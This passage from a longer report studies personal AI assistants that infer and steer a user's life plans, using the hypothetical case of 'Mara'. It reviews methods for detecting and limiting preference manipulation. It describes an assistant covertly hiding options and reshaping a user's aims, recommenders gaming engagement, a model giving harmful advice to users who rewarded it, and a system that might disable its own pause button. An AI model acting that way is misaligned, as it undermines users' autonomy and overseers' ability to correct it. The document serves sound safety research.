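*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives a more detailed account of how AI can help with life plans without taking them over. It builds on the *capability approach* of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. London and Heidari hold that everyone has a claim to the basic abilities needed to form, pursue and revise a life plan. An assistant that only helps Mara pursue a plan does not support her ability to form or revise one.

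Their model rates each possible life on each of the person's goals, without combining the ratings into one score. A life is *maximal* if no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. One of their requirements for an acceptable interaction is that, for every maximal life available to the person beforehand, she still has an option afterwards that is at least as good on every goal.

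Suppose Mara has two goals, explaining science to people and having a secure income, and rates three lives on them. The numbers are invented.

| Life | Explaining science | Secure income |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory technician | 3 | 5 |
| Teacher | 9 | 5 |
| Doctor | 6 | 9 |

Teaching and medicine are both maximal, because each is better than the other on one goal. Staying a technician is not maximal, because medicine is better on both goals. If the assistant permanently hides teaching from Mara, she has no remaining option that scores 9 for explaining science, and the assistant has violated the requirement. For London and Heidari, keeping someone from knowing that an option is available is deception, so the assistant can deceive Mara without lying.

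Suppose the assistant first spends two years making teaching seem dull to Mara, until she rates it 5 for explaining science. Medicine then beats teaching on both goals, so hiding teaching from her no longer violates the requirement. London and Heidari explicitly treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. Their requirement therefore rules out an assistant that removes Mara's options, but it can allow one that first changes how she rates them. Always judging her options by her ratings at 24 would prevent this, but it would also bring back lock-in.

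### Parents, teachers and friends

People shape one another's aims all the time. A chemistry teacher tells a shy pupil, "You think like a scientist," and twenty years later the pupil runs a laboratory. Parents shape their children's aims far more than any assistant has shaped a user's, and they start before the children can object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common criticism of autonomy, that it is a bad ideal because it overlooks how much people depend on each other. Philosophers of autonomy mostly answer that social ties and self-determination are compatible.

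This comparison shows that influence on someone's aims is not wrong in itself, even when it is deep and the person never chose it. An argument that condemned all such influence would condemn every good teacher, and we should reject it. The argument against the assistant is narrower, because it also requires that Mara could not readily see or resist what was happening. People also object when a teacher hides a scholarship letter to keep a pupil in chemistry.

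The comparison is weaker when it comes to scale. Mara's aunt wants her to be a doctor, her friend thinks she should teach, and her father would like her to move home. Their pressures partly cancel out, and Mara can compare them. An assistant is present in her calendar, email and reading at once, so it can also influence what she hears from other people. The same model may be pushing a million other users in the directions its data suggest for people like them. If its predictions reflect the same fixed ideas about technicians that a mother might have, they could change who becomes a teacher across a country rather than in one family.

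Still, people do not always influence each other well. Parents can be controlling and secretive, and children cannot inspect their parents' motives or delete their suggestions. An assistant that explained why it suggested each shift would be more open than many families. The comparison with parents is therefore a stronger objection to how this assistant behaved than to assistants in general.

### Plans people make for themselves

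A second reply is that everyone's plans confirm themselves. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why this is useful. People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. They start with an incomplete plan and fill it in later. Meanwhile, they rule out options that conflict with it and don't constantly reconsider it. If Mara had decided on medicine by herself at 24, she would have signed up for chemistry, turned down other courses and made friends at the hospital. By 30, that decision would have made her much more like a doctor.

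This shows that the looping process, in which a plan changes a person until she fits it, is a normal part of having a life plan and not sinister. But in Bratman's account, the same person who resists reconsidering can also reconsider. When Mara's doubts become serious enough, she can reopen the question. An assistant that answers each doubt with encouragement, or withholds evidence that would raise one, takes over deciding when a doubt is serious enough. Mara also knows that she made her own plan, so she is less likely to mistake her eleven years of commitment for proof that medicine was her destiny.

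People sometimes want to hand over part of this control. Mara might ask in January to be held to her application, knowing she will waver in February. London and Heidari discuss a similar case, in which someone installs software before a night out to stop herself from sending drunken messages. They consider such restrictions acceptable because the person asks for them, directs them at behaviour she can foresee, and limits how long and how far they apply.

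By these standards, the assistant may remind Mara in February of what she said, and may argue with her a little. It must not hide the open day, because she asked for help with her own wavering and never agreed to have information kept from her. A coach would likewise wrong a runner who had asked him to be strict if he threw away her letters from a rival club. A request made at 24 also does not last until 35, because the person bound by it grows less like the person who made it as time passes.

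Consent also helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Their ratings in Carroll and colleagues' examples were identical, although most people judge the two cases differently. If Diana asked her AI trainer, while rested, to nudge her when she was tired, it has permission from someone who had considered both states and could withdraw the request later. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. This means an earlier self can bind a later one, but only within limits and if she understood what she was asking. Consent counts for less when the influence has already changed the person giving it. Once Bob believed in conspiracy theories, he would gladly agree to see more of them, and Mara at 35 might approve everything the assistant did.

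### Steering someone toward a better life

The last reply is that the assistant infringed Mara's autonomy, but that it was worth it. Suppose she would have been a mediocre and unhappy teacher. Autonomy is one good among several, and few people would object to all steering if some could save a person from a miserable life. This reply is right that an infringement can sometimes be justified, so calling something a violation of autonomy doesn't settle whether it was wrong.

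London and Heidari set out four conditions for acting paternalistically toward a competent adult, adapted mostly from the philosopher Alan Goldman. These conditions don't come close to justifying what Mara's assistant did. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed, the man lacks a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off harms him much less than the wrong journey would.

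Mara's assistant fails at least two of these conditions. It didn't know what she would choose if well informed, and some of its confidence came from shifts it had booked itself. It also had years to tell her anything it thought she was missing. If it had good evidence that she would dislike teaching, it could have said so and let her go to the open day to find out. An assistant that talks to someone every day will rarely be in the position of the friend on the platform, so steering will seldom achieve much that honest advice could not.

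Reversibility also matters. If pulling someone off a train turns out to be a mistake, they lose a few minutes. Ten years of training and a large loan are much harder to undo, and by then the person may no longer want to undo them.

A small intervention might not violate a person's autonomy. Suppose Mara, exhausted after a night shift, writes an email at three in the morning withdrawing from her chemistry course. The assistant holds it until nine, tells her about the delay, and sends it at once if she insists. She loses six hours at most. If the assistant instead deleted the email and let her think the withdrawal deadline had passed, she would stay on the course and might one day be grateful, but she would not have made the decision to stay.

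## Detecting and preventing the effect

Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant wants to know whether its product has been reshaping people. It can't tell from the figures it already collects, because they all date from after the assistant had acted and the company has nothing to compare them with. Forecasts get more accurate every quarter, users give high ratings, and most of those who became doctors say they would choose medicine again. An assistant could produce these results either by learning what people wanted or by changing what they wanted.

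Asking users better questions would help only a little. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, distinguish a user's immediate approval of an action from *reflective benefit*, the user's considered judgment of whether it did them good. They warn that a system trained on approval can raise approval without increasing reflective benefit. A company that waited ten years and then asked Mara for her considered judgment would avoid that mistake, but her judgment would have the same weakness as her approval at 35.

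### Forecasts stored before the assistant acts

Before the assistant books anything, it can record its estimate of how likely Mara is to apply to medical school if it does nothing. The developer then locks the estimate so that retraining cannot revise it, and keeps it from Mara because reading it might influence her. If the locked estimates for a group average 20% but 50% of the group applies, either something made those people more likely to apply or the estimates were wrong. Retraining would have hidden this gap, as in the earlier example.

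Stored forecasts can show that outcomes differed from what was predicted, but not why. Medical schools may have added places that year, or the forecasts may have been poor from the start. To find out whether the assistant caused the difference, the developer has to check the same kind of forecast against the outcomes of similar people whom the assistant did not push.

Mara could make a forecast too. Talebirad and colleagues propose testing whether people who use a personal AI get better at predicting how they will spend their time and how late their projects will run. Similarly, the assistant could ask Mara what she hopes to be doing in two years, before it has described her in any way. Even an undecided answer, such as "Maybe teaching, maybe medicine, ask me after the summer," would be useful to keep on file.

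### A randomised test

Now suppose the company recruits 200 volunteers and assigns them at random to two arms of 100. One arm gets the assistant that acts on inferred plans. The other gets an assistant that answers questions and sends the reminders people ask for, but never acts on an inferred plan. Two years later, 50 people in the first arm and 20 in the second have applied to medical school. The gap is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

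√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = √0.0041 ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The gap is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval is about 17 to 43 points. A random draw decided who got which assistant, so more places at medical schools or a popular hospital drama would have affected both groups alike.

Detecting smaller effects takes much larger trials. If plan-based help raised applications only from 20% to 22%, the company would need roughly 6,500 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to keep testing, because in the earlier retraining example, a trial of the first version would have found only 12 of the eventual 30 points. To do this, it could keep a small, randomly chosen group off plan-based help for as long as it sells the product, though people in that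 group would miss any benefits of that help.

Members of the second arm still talk to an assistant every day, and even an ordinary conversation about chemistry can influence someone, so this arm isn't quite a no-system baseline either. The trial measures the effect that acting on inferred plans adds to that of ordinary conversation.

### Was Mara one of the thirty?

Mara was in the first arm and applied. If the assistant discouraged nobody, 20 of the 50 applicants in her arm would have applied without it, and it caused the other 30, or 60%, to apply. But if it discouraged some people who would otherwise have applied, it must have caused more than 30 others to apply to reach the same total. At the extreme, it discouraged all 20 and caused all 50 applicants to apply. So the share of applicants who applied because of the assistant is between 60% and 100%, and the trial cannot narrow that range.

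Even an exact share would describe the applicants in Mara's arm as a group, not Mara herself. Stored forecasts help somewhat because they let the company compare people who started out alike. Suppose that among people with a stored forecast near 80%, 80% apply without plan-based help and 88% apply with it. Then only 9% to 23% of the applicants who received the help applied because of it. If Mara was an applicant in that group, she probably would have applied anyway, but nobody can check whether she would have.

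The assistant could run a smaller experiment on Mara alone, with her consent. Each week a coin toss would decide whether medicine or teaching came first in her reading list. If her Saturday activities kept matching the toss, that would be good evidence that she takes the assistant's suggestions. This method works for reading lists because each week is almost a fresh start, but it can't work for a career, which she will probably choose only once or twice.

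Averages can also hide effects on the most susceptible users. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model gave harmful advice to the 2% of users who rewarded it and behaved well with the rest. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences mostly when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. A company should therefore report results for undecided users separately, and define that group before the trial begins.

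### Steering or welcome help

The 30-point gap may be harmless. Perhaps 30 people in every 100 badly wanted to be doctors but kept missing deadlines, and the assistant helped them meet those deadlines. But the same gap could come from people who had wanted to teach and became doctors because of the assistant.

What the extra applicants wrote before the trial would help show whether the assistant changed their aims. If most had written "medicine", it probably helped them do what they already wanted. If most had written "teaching", it probably did change their aims, though some may have discovered on the ward that medicine suited them.

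A second trial could test the inferred plan more directly. The company would take only people for whom the evidence is almost evenly split, and give all of them the deadlines, forms and open days for both careers. It would randomly assign the assistant to treat each person as a future doctor or as a future teacher. Any gap in applications would then come from the assistant's guess and not from practical help. When the odds are nearly even, the ordinary product's guess is already close to random, and nobody has asked its users for consent, so deliberately giving people a random guess is less different from the ordinary product than it sounds.

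Finally, researchers could show participants the full log of what the assistant did and what it left out, and ask whether they would have objected. They should ask early, for the reason given in the discussion of Christman's test.

### Penalising changes in preference

A trial detects influence only after people have been exposed to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes estimating a recommender's influence before anyone uses it. The developer trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it can predict how preferences develop. The developer then simulates the same users with a new recommender to see how their preferences would change.

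Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. The paper defines a set of "safe shifts" and treats large departures from them as suspect. Its reference points are the person's starting preferences and the preferences they would develop if the recommender chose items at random, which the paper uses as an approximation to having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items a person chooses, rated by their current preferences, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

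The experiments used simulated users whose choices were easier to predict in some regions of preference space than in others. In the main test, the recommenders trained on the true rules governing these users:

| How the chosen items score | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
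| By starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but only when judged by the preferences people had after it changed them. By their original preferences, their choices had slightly negative value. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty sharply raised the scores by the two reference points and reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

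In practice nobody knows the true rules, so a recommender would have to train on the learned model of users. With this training, the three scores still totalled 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model also made an unpenalised recommender look better than it was, which is more dangerous than making it look worse.

The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real preferences are surely messier. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Applying it to life plans would be harder still, because a recommender can learn from thousands of clicks per person, but each person has roughly one career. A random news feed is a tolerable stand-in for no news feed, but an assistant that filled Mara's Saturdays at random would be a poor stand-in for leaving her alone. The starting-preferences term also brings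 back a little lock-in, so the paper mixes it with the others.

### Leaving her aims out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different approach that doesn't require anyone to say which preferences are good. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a person's aims are. The system scores each action by the results that action would have if the delicate parts developed as they would under some default action. An action can still change Mara's aims, but the change adds nothing to the action's score.

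Suppose an application to medical school is worth 10 points. Booking a ward shift raises the chance that Mara applies by 2 percentage points because the form has a section for hospital experience, and by another 6 because she comes to want medicine more. The shift is worth 0.8 points under an ordinary objective but only 0.2 under a path-specific objective, which excludes the effect that runs through her wishes. If losing a Saturday subtracts 0.5 points, an assistant with the ordinary objective books the shift and one with the path-specific objective doesn't.

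This also deals with lock-in. The score assumes her aims will develop in the default way whatever the assistant does, so the assistant gains nothing by stopping her from changing her mind.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round for 1 point. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. In Mara's case, a path-specific assistant wouldn't try to change her mind but would adapt when she changed it herself.

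They then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift.

However, the drift continued, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. An undecided 24-year-old's career plans seem less stable, because people readily accept a plausible label. Even an assistant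 with no incentive to change Mara could book the shift for the sake of the form, and she could come home wanting to be a doctor.

The calculation is also hard. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure how much of an effect comes through each path. A trial might find that the shifts raise applications by 8 points without showing that 2 came through one path and 6 through the other. A developer has to simulate the default, assume a rule for how aims usually develop, or freeze a model of the person's present aims. Freezing is the easiest, but the assistant then plans as though Mara will want the same things at 35 as at 24.

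### Memory that keeps track of its sources

Some safeguards need no new theory. An assistant can label every entry in its memory by source: something Mara said, something she did unprompted, something she did after the assistant arranged it, or something the assistant concluded. Her statements and unprompted actions count as evidence about her aims. Her attendance at a shift the assistant booked counts for very little (in the earlier calculation, the right ratio was 1.1, not 3). The assistant's own conclusions count for nothing, because if it wrote "Mara is set on medicine" in March, rereading that note in April gives it no new evidence.

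Developers of open-source agents often do otherwise. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve projects, including four companions and four assistants built on similar mechanisms. The companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, and they added the user's refusals to the record of that relationship. The assistants used the same kind of memory mainly to track tasks. An assistant like Mara's, which keeps a theory of who she is, would be closer to the companions in this respect.

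Feng and colleagues also found that a limit is more reliable when code enforces it than when a prompt does. For example, a model may fail to follow a prompt that tells it not to treat its own notes as evidence, but code can keep those notes out of the inference step. The researchers read the software without running it, so their findings concern how developers built these agents, not how often the agents misbehave.

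Summaries also have to preserve the labels. Talebirad and colleagues recommend that every summary keep a link to its sources, and that withdrawing a source also remove the summaries and queued actions that depend on it. If Mara deletes the inference about medicine, the system should also cancel the booked shifts and delete the half-written essays.

Under this rule, the assistant has less data to work with and will be slower to offer useful help. It also can't fully separate what Mara says from what it has told her. After a year of hearing that she is set on medicine, she may say so herself, and the assistant will record this as her own statement. The best the assistant can do is keep a record of what it has told her and give more weight to what she said before it told her.

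### Goals that expire

An assistant could stop acting on an inferred plan after, say, six months unless Mara renews it. This would limit the damage from the outdated memories that Uddin and colleagues found, and a plan would lapse instead of continuing when nobody is paying attention.

The assistant can also discount evidence gradually as it ages. If the logarithm of each likelihood ratio halves every six months, an observation that once favored medicine over teaching by 9 to 1 favors it by 3 to 1 after six months and by about 1.7 to 1 after a year. Without fresh evidence, the assistant drifts back to its initial odds. Those odds came from what other technicians do, so fading alone can leave the assistant just as sure of medicine on weaker grounds, with less evidence about this particular person.

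When the assistant asks Mara to renew the plan, "What are you working toward at the moment?" is a better question than "Is medical school still your goal?", which encourages a yes, particularly at the end of a progress report. It would be better still for the assistant to stop all plan-based suggestions for a month before asking, although a month's pause will not undo a year of influence. As with Bob, Mara's answer may be sincere and still result from the assistant's influence.

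Frequent renewals would also be a nuisance, and people would start approving them without reading them. A plan that expired the week before an application deadline could delay someone by a year. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to keep reminding Mara of commitments she made herself, and to apply short expiry dates only to what it has inferred.

### Goals that people can edit

Letting people correct an inferred plan seems an obvious remedy, and Tempo already allows it. Talebirad and colleagues describe another prototype, Organizm, which keeps its memory in ordinary files that the user can read, change or delete. The user once corrected a budget that left out a recurring expense, and later plans took the correction into account. This evidence comes from six months of use by a single user, one of the researchers.

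A mistake gets corrected only if people notice it. Some participants in the Tempo study accepted flattering descriptions without checking them. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, and found that they typically added enforced limits after something had gone wrong. The interviewees understood the mechanisms unusually well, so most users would probably act later.

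An edit can also freeze the plan if the software protects the edit from every later update, as Tempo does. Ignoring Mara's edits would be worse, but the assistant could date each edit and let it expire like any other goal. Until then, it would leave her wording unchanged and tell her when her recent behaviour no longer seemed to fit it.

### Showing rival interpretations

An estimate of 55% means that Mara's record fits medicine and teaching about equally well. The assistant could show her both readings with the evidence for each, and add that she may want neither. She would see the tutoring next to the exam searches, and it would be much harder for the assistant to describe her in passing as "someone set on medicine" in a sentence about sleep.

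This display would also influence Mara. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research in which people's stated preferences changed depending on how researchers framed the options and whether they asked people to choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. A screen that offers medicine and teaching may lead Mara to forget that she once thought about becoming a vet. Asking for her own account before showing her the options would help, as would varying their order. People will also only want to consider a limited number of interpretations of their own lives at one time.

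While several interpretations of the person's plans remain plausible, the assistant can favour actions that make sense under all of them. A chemistry course is useful for both medicine and science teaching, but a year of Saturdays on the ward is mostly useful for medicine.

### Keeping many goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build a whole objective on this idea. Their system never tries to learn what a person wants. It tries to increase the person's power to achieve whatever they might want, which they measure as

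W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over a wide range of possible goals g. V(g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they pursued it, allowing for their mistakes and what they know. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose among four has 2 bits.

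With ζ = 2 and three possible careers, the measure gives these invented results for Mara:

| What the assistant does | Doctor | Teacher | Technician | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Pursues medicine and lets the teaching deadlines pass | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Keeps track of the deadlines for both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.12 |

The assistant would track both sets of deadlines. It would gain nothing by making Mara dislike teaching, because V(teacher) is the chance that she would become a teacher *if* she tried. This removes the reward for moving her to goals that are easier to satisfy, but an assistant could still change what she wants as a side effect because it isn't penalised for doing so.

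Some good behaviour follows from the formula. The system sometimes asks for confirmation before it carries out an order, since people make mistakes and an irreversible action ends their power to decide. In a simple model with a patient person who errs 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys. It also avoids offering so many options that the person chooses badly. When it acts for several people, the formula can prevent it from taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice to give more options to others who already have a choice.

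Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated human from a goal that was not specified to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This result is encouraging, but a grid world is far simpler than a person's career.

They acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would make it harder for people to reach their goals. It might disable its own pause button if it judged its help valuable enough. It could also end up with more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. To limit the damage from flaws in the measure, they have the system favour better actions without always taking the best one.

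Life plans raise a further problem because committing to one reduces a person's open options. Becoming a doctor, for example, means giving up other things for ten years. This lowers the score at each later step, so the assistant has some reason to keep Mara from committing. That protects her up to a point, but taken too far it could leave her at 35 with excellent options and no commitment to any of them.

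### Limits on how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five constraints on how assistants may influence people. A system should keep a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values from working against one another. The person should endorse the course of events in retrospect. The system should not move their preferences too far from a baseline or make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

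The third constraint is the most directly relevant to Mara. It limits the gap between her expected preferences under the assistant's policy and those under a baseline policy, both at each moment and in total over time. As written, the limit at each moment caps the size of the gap, though the paper presents it as a way to control the speed of change.

Because the formula compares expected values, it can also miss influence whose effects average out. Let 1 stand for wanting only medicine and 0 for wanting only teaching, and suppose Mara would stay at 0.5 without the assistant. If the assistant tosses a coin and pushes her to 0.9 on heads or 0.1 on tails, her expected preference is still 0.5, so the formula detects no influence. A developer could fix this by comparing the full distribution of likely outcomes instead of only the average.

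The other constraints have gaps as well. Mara at 35 may endorse everything because the assistant influenced her. Hiding the teacher-training open day might not make any of her beliefs less accurate, since she never knew about it. And an assistant could reduce the conflict between her pleasure in tutoring and her plan to be a doctor by spoiling the tutoring for her. The constraints therefore have to be applied together, and the limit on influence matters most.

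The proposal is a formal sketch without experiments. It leaves open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow, and which baseline to use. The paper calls the baseline a normative choice. In education, for example, the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no help. For someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, staying close to the baseline could be the wrong aim. The paper's practical suggestion that requirements should grow with a system's influence is easy to accept, since an assistant that has read two years of someone's email needs requirements that a translation app doesn't.

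### Records that people interpret for themselves

Talebirad and colleagues suggest using the same data for what they call a *complementary self-model*. Mara knows how a Saturday on the ward feels, which the assistant can only infer. Over months, the assistant can notice patterns that she may not remember. It could tell her that she has cancelled three of her last five ward shifts and none of her tutoring sessions, and leave her to decide what that means.

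They warn against automatically treating predicted behaviour as an endorsed goal. A system that does this could reinforce habits the person wants to change, steer their choices, or act without authorisation. Perhaps Mara cancelled the shifts because she was exhausted, and would be dismayed if the assistant took this as a decision to give up medicine.

Even a plain record of progress can change what a person does. Talebirad and colleagues cite an analysis of 138 randomised studies in which prompting people to monitor their progress toward a goal made them more likely to reach it. That is a good reason to offer such records, but it also gives whoever picks what to monitor some influence over what the person achieves. A weekly chart of progress toward medical school is therefore plan-based help, even if it looks neutral, and Mara should choose what goes on it.

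### What Anthropic tells its models

Companies that build assistants can also write some of these safeguards into the documents that guide training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It should not encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection".

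According to one passage that closely fits Mara's case, Claude should look for the deeper goals behind a request without assuming more than is reasonable about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. An assistant that followed this would have asked Mara about medicine before filling her calendar.

The constitution is central to Claude's training, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always follow it. The constitution's standards also leave the hardest part of the problem unresolved. The "endorse on reflection" test works well for someone who would rather have the code than learn to write it, but less well for someone the assistant has influenced for years.

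*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing. It separates guidance that respects a person's agency from "technocratic imposition" by who sets the goal. In the first, the user authorises a system to help bring their actions into line with their own higher goals. In the second, someone else defines or enforces those goals. Mara's assistant would fail this test on its first day because it chose the goal without asking her. If it had asked and she had agreed to medicine at 24, it would have passed, but the developer would still need the stored forecast and the comparison group to learn how the assistant affected her afterwards.
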